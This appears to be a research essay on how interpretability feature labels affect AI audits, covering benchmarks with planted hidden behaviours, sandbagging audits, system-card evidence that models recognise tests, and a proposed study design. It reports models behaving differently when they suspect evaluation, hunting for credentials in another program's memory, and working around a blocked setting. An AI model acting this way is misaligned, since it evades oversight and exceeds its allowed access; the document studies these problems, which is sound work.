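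Of the 479 claims where an edit did change the behaviour, only 3 had an NLA description stating outright that the edited feature caused it. Weaker clues were more common, but they mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. Adding these clues to a prediction based on the conversation improved the score in the first table by only 0.1 percentage points.

Some descriptions misled the predictor, while others helped it. In a task involving the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in its instructions. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for being famous. The predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%, but changing it stopped the behaviour completely. In another case, descriptions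 revealed that Gemma had memorised a false explanation of a piece of code, and the predictor raised its probability for a true claim from 25% to 72%.

#### Why planted flaws are easier

The researchers suggest that planted flaws are easier to detect because they often activate concepts unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, that word may be active when nobody has mentioned it, and an auditor can look for anything that seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour, such as the names "max" and "min", is usually already in the prompt, so a label for it doesn't look unusual and adds little to what the auditor can see there.

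CHIVE covers only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt. Labels might be more useful for questions that such edits can't answer, such as whether a model internally represented a prompt as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. But nobody can check the answers to those questions, so the tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to doubt their results on these too.

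### Search aids and grounds for a verdict

Defenders of SAEs argue that such tests measure the wrong ability. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are better at discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance, such as what makes people click on a headline. They accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. In 113 tasks such as recognising basketball players' names, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. On their view, an auditor should use labels to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them.

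AuditBench is a reasonable test of this defence, because its agents didn't know what they were looking for. Labels worked in this way in the regulation case, but the weak overall result shows that they often don't. However, someone studying headlines has click counts for thousands of them, and can calculate which features correlate with clicks before reading any labels. The AuditBench agents had no such outcome to sort features by. The models in Pando did give yes-or-no decisions, but ten are too few to sort thousands of features reliably. SAEs might do better in an audit with many recorded examples of good and bad behaviour.

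*Would this change your answer?* questions whether auditors need help forming hypotheses. It re-examines four cases in which its researchers say an interpretability tool suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. All four come from the paper that introduced NLAs. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. The last two columns show in how many of ten attempts the published cause was among the first three hypotheses.

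| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | 10 | 6 |
| Gives the right answer and ignores a faulty calculator result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model chose a rhyme before writing the line | 8 | 10 |
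| Repeats a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10 | 10 |

The tool therefore hadn't revealed causes that were hard to think of. However, the test is small, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have given something away. Before the NLA paper appeared, researchers had also studied how models complete poems, which may have helped with the couplet. An auditor with a list of three plausible causes must still find out which is right. CHIVE tested that skill and found no benefit from the tools. The researchers accept that tools may still help generate hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many transcripts or guessing what someone has planted in a model.

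Reading feature labels also takes time away from testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor has time for 20 independent tests, each with a 2% chance of exposing the flaw. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If reading labels uses the time of six tests, leaving 14, but raises the chance per test to 5%, the overall chance becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. If the labels are misleading and lower the chance per test to 1%, the overall chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or 13%.

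In one of Wang and colleagues' audits, a false lead misdirected the agent, though the lead came from honesty steering rather than a label. The steered model mentioned the drug lithium, which its normal answer never did. The agent began to suspect a bias involving bipolar disorder and in one run spent its whole budget on that. It never tested the patient's age, which was the real trigger, and the average score fell from 3.11 to the minimum of 1.

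A wrong label mainly wastes time if the auditor tests every lead, but it can lead to a wrong verdict if the auditor treats the label itself as evidence. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that its researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped its human auditors, who might have taken suggestive labels as evidence of deliberate underperformance.

Even a correct label can make an auditor too confident if it repeats evidence they already have. An auditor who reads a suspicious conversation and then finds a "deception" feature active on it may feel that they have two independent pieces of evidence. But the feature may be active because of the same words that made the auditor suspicious. In CHIVE, clues of this kind added almost nothing to what a predictor could learn from the conversation, so seeing one should raise an auditor's confidence very little.

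### What agents can't show about human confidence

Agents in AuditBench didn't say how sure they were of their guesses. CHIVE's predictors gave probabilities, but the researchers scored only their accuracy and how well they ranked true claims above false ones. A predictor could move all its probabilities closer to 0% or 100% without changing either score, so these scores don't measure overconfidence. The code and data are public, so other researchers could rerun the test and compare the predictors' calibration with and without labels.

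That would still measure the confidence of software. A language model can produce a probability, but nobody has shown that labels affect this number the way they affect a person's sense of understanding. Agents also work differently from people. Wang and colleagues encouraged their agent to use most of its 15 turns, but with chat alone it stopped after an average of 3.4. A person whose job depended on the verdict might keep going.

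Labels could also improve people's accuracy more than they improved the agents'. An experienced programmer who saw the label about competitive programming might immediately think of hard-coded test answers and give the model an impossible problem to check. The same experience could also lead the programmer to conclude that a model was cheating when it was only reading about programming contests. AuditBench wouldn't have counted that mistake because it has no clean models.

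## How researchers and AI companies word claims based on labels

When people use feature labels in papers and safety reports, a description of some text can become a claim about what a model knows or wants. Comparing these claims with the evidence for them shows how far they go beyond it. The comparison can't show how sure the writers were or what readers came to believe, but claims that go beyond their evidence give readers a reason to be too confident.

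### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described a similar problem in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), which ridiculed AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names wishful mnemonics, a mnemonic being a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* defines the error as using such a name without evidence that the part does what the word means for humans. Researchers can make this error even when the code works well.

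McDermott proposed giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some of the understanding.

Feature labels are based on more evidence than these names were. A programmer could write UNDERSTAND before the program had done anything, whereas a labelling model writes "deception" after reading examples of text that activates the feature. But those examples support only the claim that the feature is active on text about deception. People repeat the error when they use the same word for something the model is doing. McDermott's remedy is easy to apply here because every feature already has a number. If a claim about "the deception feature" is sound, it should be just as convincing when the number and a few activating examples replace the name.

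### An audit of causal language

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured how often interpretability papers use stronger wording than their methods justify. They sorted both methods and wording into three levels, based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions.

| Level | What the evidence shows | Example of a method | Typical wording |
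|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two things occur together | Recording which features are active | "predicts", "activates on" |
| 2 | Changing one thing changes another | Switching a component off | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3 | What would have happened in a particular case, or that a component is necessary or unique | Showing that nothing else could do the job | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

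A claim had a gap if its wording implied a higher level of evidence than its method provided. For example, the claim that a model "represents" deception because a feature was active has a gap of two levels. An automatic label that correctly predicts a feature's activity is also only level 1 evidence.

The researchers took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, chosen to cover the main methods. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most gaps were one level, but 12.4% of the claims had a gap of two levels. Lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording, since gaps were about as common in the abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9%).

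Papers that searched for circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour, had the highest rate of gaps, at an average of 64% of their claims. Papers on practical applications had the lowest, at 35%. Joshi and colleagues give no separate figure for SAEs, but their counts allow a rough estimate for observational methods in general. A two-level gap occurs only when a claim based on a level 1 method uses level 3 wording. There were 23 such gaps among the 36 claims that relied on level 1 methods, so nearly two-thirds of the claims based on observation alone used the strongest kind of wording.

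#### How reliable the audit is

The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. People defined the levels, reviewed worked examples and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims using the same instructions. Each model found gaps in between 34% and 66% of the claims. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. All seven agreed on whether there was a gap for just under half of the claims.

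Even where the models agreed, they may have picked up the same assumptions from similar training data. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) makes a similar objection to Anthropic's safety tests, where most evaluators come from one family of models. It also argues that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods warrant.

The result also depends on how strong a claim "encodes" is. Many researchers use the word loosely to mean that information can be read from a model's activations. Joshi and colleagues' instructions classify it as level 3, but a checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a level 1 claim. When they reclassified the 12 claims whose gaps came only from conventional wording like this, the overall rate fell to 47.0%.

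The audit can't show that writers believed the stronger version of their claims. It treated hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged, although the annotator noted an explicit hedge for only 3 of the 99 claims with gaps. The researchers warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The rate is better read as a rough estimate of how often a literal reader could conclude too much.

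### Cautions about the first safety-related labels

Templeton and colleagues attach several warnings to the safety-related features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They distinguish knowledge of lies from lying, and they say that the mere existence of such features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They also say that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

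When Templeton and colleagues asked the model about itself, features related to destructive AI, consciousness and entrapment became active. They point out that this doesn't mean the model has malicious goals or is conscious. A model might use a feature for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless, or a feature for emotions while denying that it has emotions.

One of their labels, "treacherous turns", is more dramatic than its examples. The phrase is AI safety jargon for an AI behaving well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The activating examples include a company buying another under false pretences and a website that brings in advertising once it dominates its market. These are betrayals of a kind, so the label fits, but a reader who knows the jargon will probably think of something worse.

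Templeton and colleagues also found that the most active features aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output most. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

### Labelled features in system cards

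Wording matters more in system cards, because companies use them to report on a model's safety. The table summarizes three claims from Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Steering here means strengthening or suppressing a feature to see what changes. Other companies may word such claims differently.

| Feature label | Checks | Hedge | Conclusion |
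|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake or suspicious content" (Sonnet 4.5) | Activating examples, promoted words, steering, random features as a control | Such features explain only a small part of the variation in behaviour | The model's recognition of tests grew during training and affects some of its behaviour |
| "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" (Mythos Preview) | Activating examples, promoted words | Training on such episodes "could in principle" encourage other misbehaviour | The model represented an implied restriction as morally wrong to ignore |
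| "Unsafe and risky code" (Mythos Preview) | Activating examples, promoted words, activation descriptions, steering | No clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong | The model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe |

#### Whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, to find the features whose activity increased most. A feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" came first on two of the four sets of scenarios. It is active on false statements and made-up terms, and it makes the model more likely to output words such as "fake" and "fraud".

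People had rewritten the automatic labels of all four features that the researchers singled out. The new labels may well be better, but the published ranking gives only the new wording, so readers can't compare them with the automatic ones. The feature that increased most on the financial crime scenarios, "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", isn't one of the four. Choosing the labels that fit a hypothesis is a sensible way to decide what to test, but the resulting list looks more coherent than the full ranking.

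The team tested the hypothesis, and the results are far stronger evidence than the label alone. In one set of 100 scenarios, the model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. When the researchers suppressed directions they thought were related to this suspicion, the model mentioned it less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions but stayed at zero for some others. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the increase probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

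It still doesn't establish that the feature is about tests. A feature for fake or suspicious content might also make a model wary of real fraud, and suppressing that feature could make the model less wary in general. That would fit the most common failure, going along with harmful instructions. In the later card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic raises the related possibility that asking whether it is being tested is simply one way the model recognizes misuse (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). If the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, the results understate the danger in ordinary use, but if it is wary of anything suspicious, it might be just as wary of a real criminal.

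Anthropic acknowledges that the suppressed directions might mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. It considers this less likely partly because the features' examples and promoted words don't seem to be about ethics. Its interpretation of the experiment therefore depends partly on its interpretation of the features, and would be weaker if it had misinterpreted them.

Labels have also supported reassuring claims. Anthropic reports that its comparison found no features related to deception or secrecy, but warns that the experiments were "far from airtight". A bland or mistaken label could also have led researchers to miss a relevant feature.

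For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used activation descriptions to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested. It found awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, and unspoken awareness in about 0.3% of turns in ordinary internal use. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that the descriptions don't indicate test awareness everywhere, but they agreed only weakly with a second method based on contrasting prompts. Anthropic's term "latent evaluation awareness" sounds more definite than its definition, which covers any case where such tools suggest that the model thinks it is being tested, whether or not the model also says so.

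#### From an active feature to awareness

The guilt claim has the weakest support of the three. The model had to delete some files but lacked the tool for it, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this, the "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature became active. Anthropic writes that the model "internally represents" ignoring the restriction "as morally wrong", but reports no steering for this episode. Anthropic hedges about what training on the episode might lead to, but doesn't hedge the claim that the model represented something as wrong.

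Steering matters because strengthening features with similar labels can have opposite effects in different models. In the credential case, the model had no credentials for a task, so it searched for some in another program's memory. The "unsafe and risky code" feature was most active when the model proposed tools for copying that memory. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse the task and call it unsafe, although the label might lead a reader to expect more risky behaviour. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary methods instead. By contrast, when Templeton and colleagues greatly strengthened an "unsafe code" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote code with a security flaw.

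Anthropic suggests that the feature in Mythos Preview represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. In some other settings, strengthening the feature moderately made misbehaviour more common, while strengthening it further led mostly to refusals. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing the results, which nobody could have predicted from the label.

Anthropic was more careful about another episode, in which the model tried to get around a blocked setting. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the activation descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was circumventing a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". That distinction would also have been useful in the guilt case. However, this more cautious reading relied on the activation descriptions,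 which Anthropic warns may be confabulated.

Summaries leave little room for such distinctions. In the April card, Anthropic wrote that features often indicated "some degree of awareness" that an action was unsafe or broke rules. The executive summary of Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The two statements are about different models, so the firmer wording may reflect stronger evidence, but readers can't tell from the summary alone.

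None of these cases shows whether the labels were necessary for the conclusions. Finding out would require asking people to explain the behaviour without the labels, much as CHIVE asked language models to do for four published debugging cases.

### How other people repeat the claims

Anthropic groups four of Sonnet 4.5's feature labels as relevant to "evaluation awareness": "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". None of the four mentions an evaluation. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a researcher summarizes them as features "related to evaluations", including one for "AI safety". The news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, writes that the model "appeared to learn how to recognize when it was being set up".

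A feature that responds to false statements and made-up terms is thus presented as evidence that a model can spot a trap. Both writers also describe the steering experiment, so they weren't relying on the labels alone, and Transformer notes that misbehaviour increased only "in some cases". The labels may not have caused the stronger wording, since Anthropic had already drawn the conclusion about tests. No one asked readers what they believed afterwards, how sure they were, or whether they would have been less sure if the article had identified the features only by number.

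## How an auditing study can separate better detection from higher confidence

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that partial or mistaken analysis of a model can give people false confidence that it is safe. They also propose three ways to measure whether explanations help people. Two compare how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour, or fix its errors, with and without an explanation. The third measures how far people agree about what an explanation means, though they may agree about a label that is wrong. None of the three records how sure people are.

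An experiment on feature labels would need a verdict, a confidence rating and a known right answer for every audit. It would also need groups of auditors who differ only in the labels they see.

### Four versions of one tool

Researchers would randomly assign each auditor one of four versions of the same tool. For every model, the tool would list a fixed set of features, such as the 40 most active on a standard set of prompts. Auditors in every group could also chat with the model.

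| Group | Activating examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | Yes | None |
| Real labels | Yes | The usual machine-written labels |
| Shuffled labels | Yes | Real labels taken from other features |
| Labels alone | No | The usual machine-written labels |

The practical result is the difference between the examples-alone and real-labels groups, which shows what labels add to evidence that auditors already have. The shuffled-labels group helps explain that difference, because its labels are as fluent as the real ones but don't describe the features beside them. If auditors with real labels and auditors with shuffled labels are both more confident than auditors with examples alone, the presence of a label is probably enough to raise confidence, as empty explanations may be enough to raise trust. The labels-alone group shows what the examples contribute. If its members are as confident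 as auditors who have both labels and examples, but less accurate, they are treating labels as a substitute for evidence.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a similar control in experiments where 1,150 people learned to predict an image classifier's answers. Some saw only its past answers. Others also saw either a heat map of what had influenced each answer or an uninformative map that marked eye-catching parts of the image. By the end of a task with huskies and wolves, people predicted correctly 63% of the time with no map, 61% with the uninformative map and 84% with the best real one, so the map's content mattered, not just its presence. In another task, with images that the classifier often got wrong, none of the real maps gave an overall benefit. The researchers measured usefulness by accuracy alone, so an auditing study would also have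 to measure confidence.

Colin and colleagues also put each person in only one group, because people who see the same material twice learn from the first viewing. Auditors have another reason to stay in one group, since someone who has caught the tool showing false labels will distrust real labels later.

#### Shuffling the labels

Researchers should take the replacement labels from the thousands of features that aren't on the page. If they only shuffled labels among the page's 40 features, the same phrases would still be there, and a label about AI regulation could still lead an auditor to a bias against AI laws, even if it appeared beside the wrong examples. The replacements should also sound about as alarming as the original labels, which raters could check beforehand. Otherwise, the shuffled page might make auditors less suspicious just because it mentions deception less often.

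Some shuffled labels will be obviously wrong. An auditor who sees "tax law" beside a set of recipes may soon ignore all the labels, and will then behave like someone who was given only the examples. If shuffled labels don't raise confidence, the reason could be that auditors noticed they were wrong, so researchers should ask them about this after the last verdict. A later study could shuffle only a quarter of the labels, which is closer to how auditors encounter wrong labels in practice.

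#### Time and search

Every auditor should spend the same time on each model, perhaps 30 minutes. Auditors with labels may feel ready sooner, and if they left early, researchers couldn't separate the effect of labels from the effect of doing less work. Researchers could ask for a provisional verdict as soon as the auditor feels ready and a final one at the end of the 30 minutes. The provisional verdicts would show whether labels save time or make people stop too soon.

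The main experiment should also disable searching by label, so that all groups look at the same features. This removes the benefit of labels that experienced users seem to value most. A second experiment could allow label search, but then a gain in accuracy might come from finding better features, understanding them better, or both.

A fifth group with only the chat would show whether the features help at all. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) describes an experiment with two such baselines, one without any AI advice and one with advice but no explanations.

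### Flawed and clean models

The study might use 60 models: 30 clean, 20 with planted flaws and 10 with flaws that arose naturally. Each auditor would examine 10 models drawn at random, so they couldn't deduce the last few answers from how many flawed models they had already found.

All auditors should know that about half the models are flawed. Otherwise, they might guess different shares, and a page of alarming labels could change their guesses. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, used a sentence about the share of AI texts to shift the models' bias towards one answer.

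#### Checking planted flaws

A planted flaw gives auditors a known right answer only if the model actually has the flaw. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked this for 13 smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen 3 14B in addition to their main Llama models. They decided in advance that a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. They also required the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and the original Qwen model's to be above 20 percentage points.

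Only seven models passed the check. The failures included models trained to flatter users, promote themselves and favour Russia's interests. The prompts may partly explain these failures, but an auditor who finds no flaw in one of these models could well be right. Researchers should run a similar check on every flawed model before recruiting auditors.

#### Making clean models

The original model is a poor example of a clean one because retraining can change a model in ways unrelated to the flaw, and auditors might learn to recognise retrained models instead of flawed ones. Kane and colleagues trained a matching control for each of five flaws they had planted themselves, using the same user prompts as for the flawed model but with well-behaved answers. They then tried ten prompting attacks on each pair, and none made the flawed model reveal its behaviour more often than the control did.

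Clean models may still have flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from their base model, and they warn that auditors may find real flaws other than the intended one. Counting such a discovery as a false alarm would mark a correct answer as wrong. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving auditors a list of the kinds of behaviour that count as flaws. Judges who don't know which group an auditor was in could also review every flaw reported in a clean model.

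Kane and colleagues developed another check. They retrain a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but adjust only a small share of the parameters that training would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily. In one test, they adjusted 5% of these parameters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model. The model reached 64% of the score that full training produced for pretending to have run computer code, but 0% for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that triggered the pretence but none that triggered the other two behaviours. The method can't certify that a model is free of unwanted behaviours, because its error rates are unknown and it tests only behaviours that someone has thought of.

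#### Natural flaws

The study needs natural flaws because labels may help more with planted ones, which can leave unusually clear traces. Kane and colleagues used two natural flaws: Qwen's false claims about running code and the apparent emotional distress that Gemma 3 27B expresses in long conversations. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) provides many more candidates in a catalogue of over 1,300 behaviours elicited with automated techniques.

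A natural flaw doesn't come with a matching clean model. Researchers could instead ask auditors about one named behaviour, such as whether the model claims to have run code when it hasn't. For clean cases, they could use behaviours that a thorough search has failed to trigger, or ask the same question about a model that isn't known to have the flaw. A failed search doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent, so a few cases may be wrongly labelled clean. Checking for a named behaviour is also easier than looking for an unknown one, so researchers should report the two kinds of verdict separately.

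### Recruiting, instructing and debriefing auditors

The study should include both novices, such as programmers who have never used an SAE, and experts who work with SAEs. Experiments on programmers have given conflicting results about whether novices or experts gain more from names and summaries. Researchers should randomise the two groups separately, so that each version of the tool has the same mix of novices and experts. Everyone would first practise on a model and then learn the correct answer for it.

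All four groups should receive the same instructions. If only some auditors read that they would receive "AI-generated explanations", that phrase might raise their confidence before they saw a label. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested whether describing a system as adaptive AI changes what users expect of it, using word puzzles whose difficulty did not depend on the description.

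Researchers could instead tell all auditors that the tool has several versions and that any text it displays may be wrong. This is true for everyone, and it gives the shuffled-labels group fair warning without revealing the shuffle. But it may make people more careful than they would be at work, so the study might underestimate the overconfidence that labels normally cause.

Auditors with shuffled labels will have spent about five hours reading false statements. After their last verdict, researchers should ask whether they suspected anything, then tell them what was done and why. Researchers should also explain that a low score doesn't reflect the auditor's skill, offer to delete the auditor's data, and provide the correct labels for the features the auditor saw. The correct labels are especially important for experts, who may meet the same features again in publicly available models and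 remember the false meaning.

The debriefing has to wait until the end. Auditors also shouldn't learn their scores before then, because people who discover they were wrong will adjust their confidence.

### Scoring the verdicts

After examining each model, the auditor would answer "flawed" or "clean", describe any flaw in one sentence, and give the probability that the verdict is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Judges would score the descriptions separately, since an auditor can correctly call a model flawed for the wrong reason.

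Auditors should not have a "not sure" option. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were humans or AI, allowed that answer and excluded it when calculating sensitivity. If an auditing study did the same, and labels made auditors choose "not sure" less often, the groups with and without labels would be scored on different sets of models. Auditors can express the same doubt by giving a verdict with 50% confidence, which keeps the verdict in the data.

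#### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors in two groups each give 20 verdicts, on 10 flawed models and 10 clean ones.

| | Examples alone | Examples with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Verdicts right | 70% | 70% |
| Discrimination, *d*′ | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Average confidence | 72% | 84% |
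| Overconfidence | 2 points | 14 points |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.230 |

The *d*′ values come from the same formula as in the perception experiments:

examples alone: *d*′ = *z*(0.6) − *z*(0.2) = 0.253 + 0.842 ≈ 1.10

with labels: *d*′ = *z*(0.7) − *z*(0.3) = 0.524 + 0.524 ≈ 1.05

The labels made auditors say "flawed" more often, which produced one more hit and one more false alarm, but did not help them tell flawed models from clean ones. The criterion *c* measures this response bias. It is zero with labels and positive with examples alone, a bias towards "clean" that *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) would call conservative. Average confidence rose by 12 points while accuracy stayed at 70%, so overconfidence also rose by 12 points.

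A study without clean models would have made the labels look successful. It would have shown that they raised the detection rate from 60% to 70%. If auditors were equally confident about flawed and clean models, overconfidence would have risen only slightly, from 12 points (72 − 60) to 14 (84 − 70). The study would have missed the extra false alarm and most of the damage to calibration.

If an auditor has no false alarms, *d*′ has no finite value, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which the study of AI teammates also used, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, the hit rate for examples alone becomes 6.5/11 and the false-alarm rate becomes 2.5/11. The two values of *d*′ fall to 0.98 and 0.95, and the conclusion stays the same.

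#### The Brier score and the calibration gap

Unlike overconfidence, the Brier score reflects whether auditors know which of their verdicts to doubt. For each verdict, researchers take the stated confidence *p*, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (*p* − result)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If every verdict in the example has the group's average confidence, the scores are

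examples alone: 0.7 × (0.72 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.72 − 0)² = 0.210

with labels: 0.7 × (0.84 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.84 − 0)² = 0.230

But suppose the auditors with labels were 90% confident when right and 70% confident when wrong. Their average confidence would still be 84% and their overconfidence 14 points, but their Brier score would be 0.154, better than the score for examples alone. They would be too confident overall, but their confidence would better distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, which could help a company decide which verdicts to check. The study should therefore report both overconfidence and the Brier score.

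Auditors also get the best expected Brier score by reporting their actual confidence. Lower scores are better, and an auditor who believes a verdict has a 70% chance of being right expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. Researchers could base a small payment on the score, as long as every group gets the same offer.

Errors in confidence can also cancel out when overconfidence is averaged across all verdicts. For example, an auditor might give half their verdicts 60% confidence and get 80% of those right, then give the other half 90% confidence and get 70% of those right. Confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so overconfidence is zero. The calibration gap avoids this by comparing confidence with accuracy at each confidence level and averaging the sizes of the differences, which gives 20 points here. It needs many verdicts at each level, so it works better for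 a group of auditors than for one.

### How many auditors the study needs

Twenty verdicts are far too few to estimate *d*′ precisely. With 6 hits and 2 false alarms, a rough 95% interval for *d*′ runs from −0.1 to 2.3, a range that includes both guessing and very good discrimination.

For independent verdicts, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

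where *δ* is the difference the study should be able to detect and *σ* is how much the outcome varies from one verdict to the next. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To measure overconfidence, researchers subtract 1 from the confidence in each right verdict and 0 from the confidence in each wrong one. This quantity would have a *σ* of about 0.5, mainly because every verdict is either right or wrong. For the 12-point difference in the example, *n* is about 272.

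Verdicts from the same auditor aren't independent, because some people are always sure of themselves. If each auditor gives *m* verdicts and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the total has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With ten verdicts per auditor and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 517 verdicts, or 52 auditors. Four groups would take about 210 auditors and 1,050 hours of auditing. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and at 0.3 each group would need about 100 auditors. A pilot could estimate the correlation before the full study.

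Showing that labels don't improve accuracy is harder than showing that they raise confidence. If labels make no difference to accuracy, about 50 auditors per group would usually be enough to rule out a gain of 10 percentage points, but ruling out a gain of 5 points would take about 200 per group. The smaller study could therefore show that labels increase overconfidence without ruling out a small gain in accuracy. Detecting a 12-point difference between the labels' effect on experts and their effect on novices would take about four times as many people as detecting a 12-point effect overall, even with equal numbers of experts and novices.

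More auditors can't make up for having too few models, because labels may happen to suit a particular flaw. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, handled repeated answers with a mixed-effects model, which allows for stable differences between participants. An auditing study could allow for differences between models as well:

*z*(chance of answering "flawed") = *β*₀ + *β*₁*F* + *β*₂*L* + *β*₃*FL* + auditor + model

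*F* is ½ for a flawed model and −½ for a clean one, and *L* is 1 for an auditor with labels and 0 for one without. *β*₁ is the value of *d*′ without labels, and *β*₃ is how much labels change it. *β*₂ is how much labels increase auditors' readiness to say "flawed". If we ignore differences between auditors and between models, the worked example gives −0.05 for *β*₃ and 0.29 for *β*₂. The researchers should publish this analysis plan before collecting data, so that they can't choose the most striking of many comparisons afterwards.

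### Remedies worth testing

If real labels increase overconfidence, a second experiment could compare ordinary labels with versions designed to make auditors more careful. The best evidence on such designs comes from Buçinca and colleagues. In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

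| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Advice delayed or given only on request | 57% | 27% |

Delaying the advice more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, presumably because people also followed good advice a little less often. The AI told participants what to choose, whereas a label only describes a feature, so the effect on auditors could be smaller.

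#### Showing a score beside the label

The simplest remedy is to display how well a label did in tests, but Buçinca and colleagues' results aren't encouraging. One version of their tool showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure of its advice, and this made no significant difference compared with showing the explanation alone.

A label's score could also mislead auditors, because it depends on which passages the testers chose. A plain statement such as "inactive on 6 of 10 new passages that fit this label" might work better. A study can test this remedy by checking whether it lowers auditors' confidence only in verdicts that depend on poor labels.

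#### Delaying the label

The tool could hide each label until the auditor has read some examples and typed a short description of their own. Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar design, in which people made a decision before seeing the advice. In their other two designs, people either waited 30 seconds for the advice or saw it only if they clicked a button. The three designs did not differ significantly, so requiring auditors to type something may be no better than making them wait.

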